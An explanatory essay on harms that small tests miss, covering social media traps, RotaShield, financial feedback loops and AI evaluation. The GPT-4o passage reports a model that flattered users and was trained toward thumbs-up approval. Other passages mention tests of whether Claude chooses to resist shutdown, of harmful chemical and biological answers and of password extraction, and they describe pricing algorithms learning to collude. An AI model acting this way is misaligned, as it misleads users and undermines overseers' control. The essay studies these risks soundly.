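Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries on its search pages, raise the same difficulty. PPC Land's *AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8% in first randomized study* covers an experiment on 1,065 people using Chrome on desktop computers. When a summary appeared, it cut clicks to other websites by 39.8%, and users did not rate their searches any better. The experiment measured the lost clicks well, but it was too small to make publishers change what they do. If summaries cut clicks this much for all users, publishers may publish less or block Google from reading their pages, which would leave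 the summaries with less to draw on.

### What users would pay for everyone to leave

A product can also harm people who don't use it, for example by leaving them out of what their friends are doing. If so, comparing users with non-users makes the product look better than it is, because the non-users are worse off than they would be if the product did not exist.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students who used TikTok or Instagram to choose between keeping their account and deactivating it for four weeks in return for various sums. They posed this choice in three situations. To encourage honest answers, they told students that a computer would draw an offer at random, and that a student selected for the study would receive that offer only if he or she had accepted a lower price.

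| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | must receive $55 | must receive $47 |
| The student leaves after others at the university have been offered money to leave | must receive $39 | must receive $37 |
| All participating students leave together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

These are averages, and in the last situation 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product that they would rather nobody had. When asked why they stayed, users most often cited fear of missing out.

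The size of the hidden harm follows from the first and last rows. If a world without TikTok is valued at $0, using TikTok while others use it is worth −$24, because the average user would pay $24 to reach that world. Being the only one to leave is $55 worse, or −$79. An experiment that paid a few students to leave would compare −$24 with −$79 and show a $55 benefit from using TikTok. It would miss the harm because both groups would still live in a world with TikTok.

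The researchers repeated the study with navigation apps, which should do much less harm to non-users, to check whether the result only reflected a dislike of technology companies or of seeing other people on their phones. Students valued navigation apps less when everyone would lose them together, but still placed a large positive value on them.

The dollar amounts are less certain than the pattern. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may like the platforms more. The students also made their choices without having lived on a campus where most people had left the platform. On average, they thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had about a 45% chance of happening, though those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less. In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues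 (2026) add that the average payment to switch off TikTok rises from $24 to $43 when students who don't use it are included.

Studies of AI chatbots have mostly measured how much money people would need to give them up on their own. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper, found that American adults would have needed an average of $98 in July 2025, and $124.50 in March 2026, to give up chatbots for a month. On that basis, it puts the total benefit to consumers at $172 billion. That could be right, but some people may value a chatbot mainly because their colleagues or classmates have one. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, by Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, found in experiments with about 2,000 parents that they would pay much more for a teenager's AI subscription if more of the other teenagers had one.

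### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

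OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed its tests. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions without real users, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and their usage patterns suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it.

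The cause could have been scale, time or the choice of metric. OpenAI should release models more gradually and watch them more closely if the cause was scale, test them for longer if it was time, and measure something else if it was the metric.

Scale is the weakest explanation of the three. There is no sign in OpenAI's accounts that flattering one user changed how the model affected another, so there was probably little interference. Everyone in the small test was already using the sycophantic model. Full release helped people notice the problem, though, because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users and many more of them could complain.

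The short length of the test is a better supported explanation. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may enjoy praise at first but find it grating, or be harmed by it, after a few weeks. A longer test could detect such a change, as Google's did with advertisements. But OpenAI noticed a problem within about two days of the full release, so the most obvious flattery did not take months to show.

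The metric best explains why the A/B test missed the model's sycophancy. People often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them, so sycophancy could raise the ratings. OpenAI had also added these ratings as a training signal in the same update, and thought that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Training had therefore pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, and OpenAI then used thumbs-up ratings from the A/B test as evidence that the model was good. Running the test on ten times as many users would have reduced the margin of error without correcting this bias.

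This judgement relies on OpenAI's own description, and the company did not publish the size, length or results of the A/B test. Most of its remedies are ones that would help with a measurement problem. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some models, and had already promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

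Better metrics would let a small test catch a fault that affects most conversations, but the test would still miss a fault so rare that none of its users encountered it.

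## Rare harms found only after mass use

A vaccine that injures one infant in 10,000 carries the same risk for each infant whether doctors vaccinate a hundred or a million, so there is no interference. A small trial can still miss the harm because it may not include a single case.

If each use independently has probability p of causing a harm, the chance that n uses cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose an AI model fails on one query in a million. In a test of 1,000 queries, the chance of seeing no failure is 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. If users then send 100 million queries a day, the model fails about 100 times a day.

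A clean test does put a limit on the risk. To find it, one asks how large p could be before a clean result became unlikely, with a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n uses without a harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 clean queries the limit is 0.3%, which would allow 300,000 failures a day at 100 million queries a day. The testers would need about 3 million clean queries to lower the limit to one in a million.

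According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance applies the same rule to side effects found only after launch, which can make a side effect look more common than it is. The rule also holds only if the investigators would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked.

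### The RotaShield vaccine

Many harms also occur without the treatment, so a trial has to detect an excess over the usual rate, which is harder than finding a single case. In August 1998, American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Its harm was intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment of the bowel folds into another. Before the vaccine, hospitals in New York treated about 51 cases a year for every 100,000 infants.

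CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) reports that 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 controls developed intussusception in the trials before licensing. Vaccinated infants made up 68% of the total, so even if the vaccine were harmless, there would have been a 39% chance that at least five of the six cases fell among them. Later studies estimated one extra case per 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants, which would have meant only one or two extra cases in the trials.

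The trials gave grounds for suspicion, since three of the five intussusception cases came within about a week of a dose. The package insert listed the condition as a possible side effect, and officials asked doctors to look out for it. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, it also had a search term in VAERS, the national system that collects reports of possible side effects from doctors, manufacturers and families.

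By early July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception. In 12 of them, symptoms began within a week of a dose. CDC calculated that chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose, so the count was not alarming. But doctors report only some of the cases they see. The timing was also odd, because 13 of the 15 infants fell ill after the first of the three doses. And in the previous eight years, VAERS had received only four such reports after any other vaccine.

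CDC then checked two sets of medical records. At a health insurer in northern California, the rate was 314 per 100,000 infant-years in the week after vaccination and 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. In Minnesota, the rate in the week after vaccination was 292. Both post-vaccination rates came from a handful of cases, and neither study was large enough to show a statistically significant difference. But because three weak sources all suggested the same risk, CDC advised doctors on 16 July 1999 to postpone vaccination.

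Larger studies confirmed the link. *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004) describes a study across 19 states that found intussusception was 37 times as likely three to seven days after a first dose as in unvaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. By the end of the year, VAERS had 112 reports of cases that began before mid-August, so most of them arrived after the public warning. Such a system can help detect a possible harm, but its counts are a poor measure of how common the harm is.

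The harm from RotaShield was fairly easy to trace to the vaccine. The condition, intussusception, was distinctive, appeared within days of vaccination, and affected about one infant in 10,000. Iskander and colleagues contrast it with illnesses that develop slowly, which are much harder to link to a vaccine.

The makers of the next vaccine, RotaTeq, ran a trial large enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) reports that the trial enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. Even with 60,000 infants, the designers expected only eight cases during the main follow-up period if the vaccine was harmless. They therefore aimed to rule out a tenfold increase in risk, and acknowledged that no single study can prove a risk is absent. In simulations, a vaccine as dangerous as RotaShield crossed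 the trial's safety limits 85% to 91% of the time.

The trial, one of the largest ever run before a vaccine was licensed, found no increase and ruled out a risk as large as RotaShield's. Studies after launch did find an increase. In a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial, Glass and Parashar put the risk from RotaTeq and a rival vaccine at roughly 1 to 5 cases per 100,000 infants, several times lower than RotaShield's. At that rate, the 35,000 infants who received RotaTeq in the trial would have had fewer than two extra cases, too few for the trial to detect.

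### Measuring how close a model comes to failing

A vaccine trial records whether each infant fell ill, but not how close the healthy ones came to falling ill. With a language model, testers can measure this. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before choosing each one, it computes a probability for every possible token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, even if it is one in a billion and nobody has seen the model produce it.

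In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, predicted failures that had not yet happened. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's response to it shows a given behaviour. A query that the model nearly always refuses may have an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and would almost certainly look safe to a tester who tried it once.

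Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high those probabilities will get across many more queries than they have tested. They use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Just as averages of many values tend towards a bell curve, the largest values tend, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that their largest values follow the Gumbel family. They justify this partly by analogy with how language models steadily improve with more training, but mainly by checking that it fits.

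They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, this share falls exponentially as the score rises, so its logarithm follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The highest score to expect among n queries is roughly the score that a share S = 1/n of queries exceeds. Solving for that score gives −(ln n + b)/a.

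Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth-highest elicitation probability, which about one query in 100 reaches, is 10⁻⁸. The highest, which about one in 1,000 reaches, is 10⁻⁴. If the scores between them lie on a straight line, the forecasts are as follows.

| Number of queries | Score | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 0.000001% | test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | test |
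| 10,000 | −1.53 | 1% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 10% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 | 32% | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.69 to the score, which halves the exponent of the probability, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² and so on. The developer has seen no failures, so the rule of three shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. With the line, the developer can also predict that 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces the behaviour about one time in ten.

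A model can also be risky when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk and the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

### From hundreds of queries to tens of thousands

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely several versions of Anthropic's Claude were to give a particular harmful answer. They then made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries and checked those forecasts against sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In another experiment, they varied the standing instructions given to Claude and measured how often it chose a misaligned action, such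 as resisting shutdown, in multiple-choice questions.

The log-normal method, used for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the scores and extrapolates from it. The curve's shape depends mostly on ordinary queries, whereas the Gumbel method uses only the most dangerous ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
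|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, harmful information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest elicitation probability, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The direction of the error also matters, because a developer who relies on an underestimate may release an unsafe model. For harmful information, the Gumbel method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

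The Gumbel method's forecasts of the highest elicitation probability came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That figure apparently covers all the test sizes, including the smallest. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for harmful information came within a factor of ten.

If the average error of 1.7 covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method fits a line to only ten scores, so one unusual query in the test can tilt it. Some error is also unavoidable because the highest value among 90,000 queries depends on chance. The method seems good enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely, but I would not trust a single forecast as proof of safety.

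### Work on tail risks in 2026

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed answer per topic, although a model could give the same information in thousands of wordings. Estimating the total probability of harmful answers normally requires sampling, which is slow if such answers are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) describe a faster method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this unsafe version, and correct the estimate for the difference between the two versions.

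For example, suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in an unsafe version. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, it appears about 50 times. Each appearance is weighted by 1/1,000, the ratio of the two probabilities, so the estimate for the original model is 50 × 1/1,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, there is a 95% chance that the answer would not appear at all. In tests on small open models, this method matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples.

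The same study shows that testing only one answer per request can miss harmful answers. The most likely answer from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models tested, was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Angell and colleagues also accurately forecast the highest risk among unseen queries, but their test was easy. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into two groups, so nearly every request had versions in both, and the group they forecast was only about twice as large as the one they forecast from. Their method requires access to the model's internals, and they tried it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering.

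Other researchers have looked for ways around these requirements. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and put more effort into partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) is aimed at agentic models, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. All of these methods estimate risk by making failures easier to find, which could itself be dangerous if the failure is a harmful action.

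Extrapolation avoids that danger, but it did badly in an independent test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the Gumbel method to real user prompts labeled toxic in the dataset, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

Jones and colleagues divide the error into several parts. One is noise from having few test queries, which on average makes the forecasts slightly too high. Another appears if the tail is curved instead of straight, and can make the forecast too high or too low. The most worrying part comes from rare kinds of query that the test set lacks, because these always make the forecast too low. If one prompt in 100 million belongs to a dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts has a 1% chance of including one, while a deployment of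 ten billion will include about 100. A line fitted to the other prompts' scores cannot reveal such prompts. They wrote their queries for each topic from a single set of instructions, which probably gave them fewer odd kinds of query than real users would send.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures fall on the line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error to about a third while barely changing the model. They have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Training a model against a risk score may also teach it to lower the score without becoming safer.

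### When users send different queries

Every forecast described here assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Schwarzer and Niekum tested what happens when this assumption fails by giving a model a secret password and trying to extract it. When they made forecasts from only the mildest kind of attempt and checked them against the other kinds, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also proved that in a large enough deployment, two sets of queries can have very different worst cases even if they are almost identical by standard measures.

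Small changes in wording can also affect the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

Developers can reduce this problem by drawing test queries from real use. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast, much as VAERS kept collecting reports on RotaShield. That would help if queries drift gradually, but less so against attackers who change their queries once they learn what works, a case the experiments did not include. Even if a forecast of 100 failures a day is correct, those failures could be scattered or could strike many users at once.

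These methods also assess each answer separately. If an AI system wrote excellent applications for everyone in the town with 200 jobs, they would detect no problem, although the applicants' average chance of being hired would not improve.

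## Case studies of market-wide feedback between algorithms

A trading rule that protects one investor can cause a crash if many investors use it. Suppose a pension fund programs its computer to sell some shares whenever prices fall. The fund's sales push prices down slightly. If other funds use the same rule, the lower prices make their computers sell too, which lowers prices further and causes more selling.

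Whether this loop dies out depends on how much of the market follows the rule. Suppose investors who follow it sell 2% of their shares for every 1% fall in price, and that selling 1% of all shares lowers prices by 2%. If these investors hold a fraction s of all shares, a 1% fall makes them sell 2s% of all shares, which lowers prices by a further 4s%. The table shows what happens after bad news lowers prices by 5%.

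| Share of the market using the rule | Further falls, round by round | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2%, 0.01%, … | 5.2% |
| 10% | 2%, 0.8%, 0.3%, … | 8.3% |
| 20% | 4%, 3.2%, 2.6%, … | 25% |
| 30% | 6%, 7.2%, 8.6%, … | no limit until the sellers run out of shares or new buyers arrive |

An investor who tried the rule when 1% of the market used it would sell at close to the expected prices and reasonably conclude that it worked. When more than 25% of the market uses it, each round of selling is larger than the one before. Retraining a predictive model can fail to converge for a similar reason.

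### Portfolio insurance in 1987

In the 1980s, American pension funds adopted a trading rule called portfolio insurance. Grossman (1987) gives a simple example in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility*. An investor owns 100 shares at $10 each and never wants to have less than $900. In each of two periods, the price rises or falls by 10%. If it first falls to $9, the investor sells everything and keeps the $900 in cash. If it first rises to $11, the investor can keep the shares, because they would still be worth $990 after a fall in the second period.

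Real portfolio insurers sold more gradually. They mostly sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows the whole market, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than shares. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which Nicholas Brady chaired, an insurer following the typical model would sell more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall. The task force also found that funds with this protection typically put more money into shares because they expected to be able to sell quickly.

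The fall began on Wednesday 14 October 1987 with ordinary bad news. The American trade deficit was about $1.5 billion larger than investors had expected, and members of Congress proposed to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. According to their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One adviser told a client over the weekend to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could work out that the insurers had fallen behind, so they sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

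On 19 October 1987, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, and three of them sold nearly $2 billion of shares directly. One institution sold 13 batches of almost $100 million each. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between the futures and stock markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% that day, even though the insurers had sold only a small fraction of what their models required.

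Insured portfolios totaled $60 billion to $90 billion, only 2% to 3% of an American stock market that had been worth a little over $3 trillion by the task force's figures. But on Monday the insurers accounted for over 40% of trading in the main index futures, excluding floor dealers trading for themselves. Prices depend on how many buyers are available at that moment, and most shareholders were not trading. If quickly selling 1% of all shares lowers prices by 20% instead of 2%, the loop in the example becomes unstable once 2.5% of the market uses the rule.

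The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". The market could easily absorb one insurer's sales, so each insurer adopted a plan that relied on finding buyers. Together, the plans required far more buyers than there were.

### Why prices did not reveal the danger

Grossman had described this danger at a conference in June 1987, four months before the crash. He compared portfolio insurance with buying a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. If many investors want protection, they bid up the price of put options. They can see from the price that protection is expensive, and other traders can see that they may soon be able to buy from many forced sellers.

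Portfolio insurance imitates a put option through a plan to sell as prices fall. Because nobody buys the option itself, no market price shows how many investors have made such a plan. Traders who might buy after a fall therefore have to set money aside without knowing how much they will need.

Suppose that half the time nobody uses portfolio insurance, and half the time the investors who use it will have $20 billion of shares to sell after bad news. Buyers who cannot tell which situation they are in might set aside $10 billion. That money sits idle in the first case and is $10 billion too little in the second. If the buyers had known what proportion of investors were insured, they could have set aside the right amount each time.

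Some evidence suggests that this ignorance was real. Even after questioning hundreds of market participants, the task force could only narrow the insured total to between $60 billion and $90 billion. It also reported that the total had more than quadrupled during 1987. That is hard to reconcile with the Los Angeles Times' *New ‘Program’ Trading Alters Face of Market*, which put the pension assets covered at $30 billion in September 1986.

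Grossman said that portfolio insurance was useful and that his argument did not show it had made markets more volatile. He also accepted that if its use changed slowly, traders could learn about it from the size of price movements and adjust. Later, in *Program Trading and Market Volatility* (1988), he examined ten months of daily data and found no relation between volatility and the intensity of program trading, the buying and selling of whole baskets of shares. This is good evidence against the claim that computer trading always disturbs prices, but weaker evidence about crashes, because a feedback loop that becomes unstable only after a large fall would barely affect an average over ordinary days.

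It remains uncertain how much portfolio insurance contributed to the 1987 fall. GAO's *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988), from the investigative office of the US Congress, attributed the crash to a combination of economic, political, psychological and trading factors. London shares were down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York had opened, though some American fund managers were selling in London to get ahead of the rush. The task force's trading records show that the insurers sold heavily as prices fell, but not how far prices would have fallen without their selling.

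### Similar hedge funds in August 2007

Twenty years later, investors using a rule that normally steadied prices got into similar trouble. Many quantitative hedge funds, which choose investments by computer, were market-neutral, meaning that they bought some shares and bet against an equal value of others so that a general rise or fall would have little effect on them. Between 7 and 9 August 2007, several of the most successful funds lost heavily, although the wider stock market rose on the first two days.

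Funds do not publish their trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. The amount invested in share i is proportional to

−(Rᵢ − Rₘ),

where Rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day and Rₘ is the average return. The strategy makes money when prices bounce back. It also tends to calm the market, because it buys what others are selling.

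The first row of the table shows the simulated returns without extra borrowing. The second shows the returns with $4 of purchases and $4 of opposite bets for every $1 of the fund's own money.

| | 7 August | 8 August | 9 August | 10 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less borrowing | −1.16% | −2.83% | −2.86% | +5.92% |
| More borrowing | −4.64% | −11.33% | −11.43% | +23.67% |

Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund suddenly sold its portfolio, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Funds using similar methods and data had bought many of the same shares, so their portfolios lost value too. Some then hit limits set by their lenders or their own risk managers and had to sell, which spread the losses further. The rapid recovery on 10 August fits this explanation, since a lasting change in the companies' value would not have reversed so quickly. A fund that kept its portfolio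 all week would have lost less than 2%, but one that sold on the 9th would have lost over a quarter of its money and missed the rebound.

The strategy's popularity had contributed to the danger because more funds were likely to own the same shares and competition had reduced the profit from each trade. The simulated strategy's average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, before trading costs. To match its 1998 return, a fund in 2007 would have needed more than four times as much leverage (the size of its positions relative to its own money).

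A test on historical data would have been falsely reassuring. The same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management began to collapse. Khandani and Lo suggest this was because fewer funds then combined this kind of share trading with risky bonds, less money followed the strategy, and its users borrowed less.

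Khandani and Lo stress that their first account relied on indirect evidence. In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction records and traced the disturbance to a brief round of selling on 1 August 2007 and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. They also concluded that some traders who normally stood ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew, starting on 8 August. These findings support the explanation but still do not identify the fund that sold first.

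### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Staff at the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated the crash and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

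At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 index of big companies, worth about $4.1 billion. Mother Jones (2010) named the seller as Waddell & Reed Financial, of Kansas. The seller used an algorithm set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. The regulators noted that when the same investor had once used methods that took account of price and time, selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time the sale took 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

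An algorithm that tries to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume can respond to activity that it helped to create. If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, it tries to sell 1,800 in the next. Suppose fast traders buy those contracts and quickly pass them to one another, doubling total trading to 40,000 contracts a minute. The algorithm then tries to sell 3,600, although no new long-term buyer has arrived.

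The regulators found that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, at first bought some of the E-Mini contracts but soon began selling to reduce their holdings. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. At 2:45:28 the exchange's systems paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Its price steadied and then rose, but many individual shares kept falling because automated traders had withdrawn from them. Some shares traded for as little as a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades.

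Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), used records that identified the account behind every E-Mini trade and found that high-frequency traders had not started the fall and did not change their usual trading pattern when prices dropped. These firms normally hold small positions for very short periods, so they are useful when a buyer and a seller arrive a few seconds apart, but they cannot absorb a $4 billion sale that lasts many minutes.

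The cause is disputed. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-Mini market, replied that the order was a legitimate hedge and made up less than 9% of trading while it was being carried out. But much of the other trading was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, so the small share does not show that the order had little effect. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to this offence, known as spoofing, but the plea does not show how much his orders affected the market that afternoon. An unsettled market, a carelessly designed algorithm, false orders and fast traders were all present at once, and the records show the sequence of events much more clearly than how much each factor contributed.

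### British pension funds in 2022

Borrowing limits, more than trading software, drove the feedback loop in Britain's government bond market in September 2022. Many pension funds used liability-driven investment, a strategy of borrowing to buy extra government bonds so that the value of their assets would move in line with the value of the pensions they owed. This was a sensible way for any one fund to reduce risk.

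Suppose a fund has £100 of its own money and borrows £200 to hold £300 of bonds. If bond prices fall by 10%, it has £270 of bonds and only £70 of its own money. To hold three times its own money again, it has to sell £60 of bonds, leaving £210. A 10% fall therefore makes it sell 22% of its bonds, much like a portfolio insurer in 1987. It could avoid selling by adding cash, but many funds could not raise cash within days.

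On 23 September 2022 the UK government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and bond prices dropped. Funds sold bonds to meet their lenders' demands for collateral, and their sales pushed prices lower. The Bank of England later said it had expected them to sell at least £50 billion of long-term bonds within a short time, in a market that normally traded about £12 billion a day. It began buying bonds on 28 September and had bought £19.3 billion by 14 October. The purchases ended the spiral, so nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

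### Circuit breakers and the days without a crash

Markets may now be better able to contain these loops. The 1987 task force recommended circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall to give buyers time to arrive. American exchanges adopted them in 1988, and regulators added price limits for individual shares after the flash crash. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, circuit breakers halted trading across the market on four days, and the exchanges kept working through some of the largest falls since 1987. On 5 August 2024, Japan's Nikkei index fell more than 12% as investors abandoned similar bets funded with borrowed yen, but it regained most of the loss the next day because buyers were plentiful.

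Some of the most telling evidence for trading halts comes from the 1987 crash. On the Tuesday after the crash, the main index futures fell 27% between 10 a.m. and 12:15 p.m., when the exchange suspended trading in them. That stopped most portfolio insurers from selling, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. Futures trading resumed just after 1 p.m., the insurers started selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The halt and resumption came close to switching the feedback loop off and on again, although companies were also announcing share buybacks that day, which may have supported prices.

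Trading halts have limits. In January 2016, China suspended its new circuit breaker within a week of introducing it, after investors appeared to rush to sell before trading stopped. A halt based on a market index would not have helped the quantitative funds in 2007, because the S&P 500 rose on the first two days of their losses and fell only about 3% on the third, too little to trigger one. In Britain, the sellers needed cash more than a pause in trading. Huge purchases by central banks also did much to calm markets after the shocks of 2020, so the recovery does not show that halts and ordinary buyers would have been enough.

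The frequency of dangerous loops is also hard to estimate, because investigators write reports about days when something went wrong. For example, on the morning of Thursday 15 October 1987, portfolio insurers sold about $380 million of futures in half an hour, more than a quarter of the trading by outside customers. The Dow opened 20 points down, but by 3:30 p.m. it was down only four. Few people would have studied that day if the week's trouble had ended there. To estimate how often crashes happen, researchers would need a record of every time many investors used the same rule, including the times when nothing happened. They would also need comparable markets where fewer people used the rule to estimate its effect.

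### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Most petrol stations compete with only a few neighbours. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues used these small local markets in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020) to study German stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two competing stations, neither, one or both could be using the software.

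When only one of two competing stations adopted the software, average margins (retail price minus wholesale cost) did not change. When both adopted it, margins rose by 28%. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. Better demand prediction is therefore unlikely to explain the increase, since it would have helped those stations too. A company that tested the software at one station in each town would have missed the increase.

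Suppose two fuel stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €100. One cuts its margin to 8 cents. If the other takes hours to respond, the first might sell 1,500 litres an hour and earn €120. If software at the other station matches the cut within minutes, the first station's sales soon return to 1,000 litres and its earnings drop to €80. When both stations have software that responds quickly, neither gains much by cutting its price, so both could charge more.

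*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, showed in simulations that algorithms can learn to keep prices high without being told to cooperate. Simple learning programs repeatedly set prices in competition with each other, each learning to increase its own profit. They could not communicate, yet they usually settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the other cut its price in response, which made the undercutting unprofitable, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

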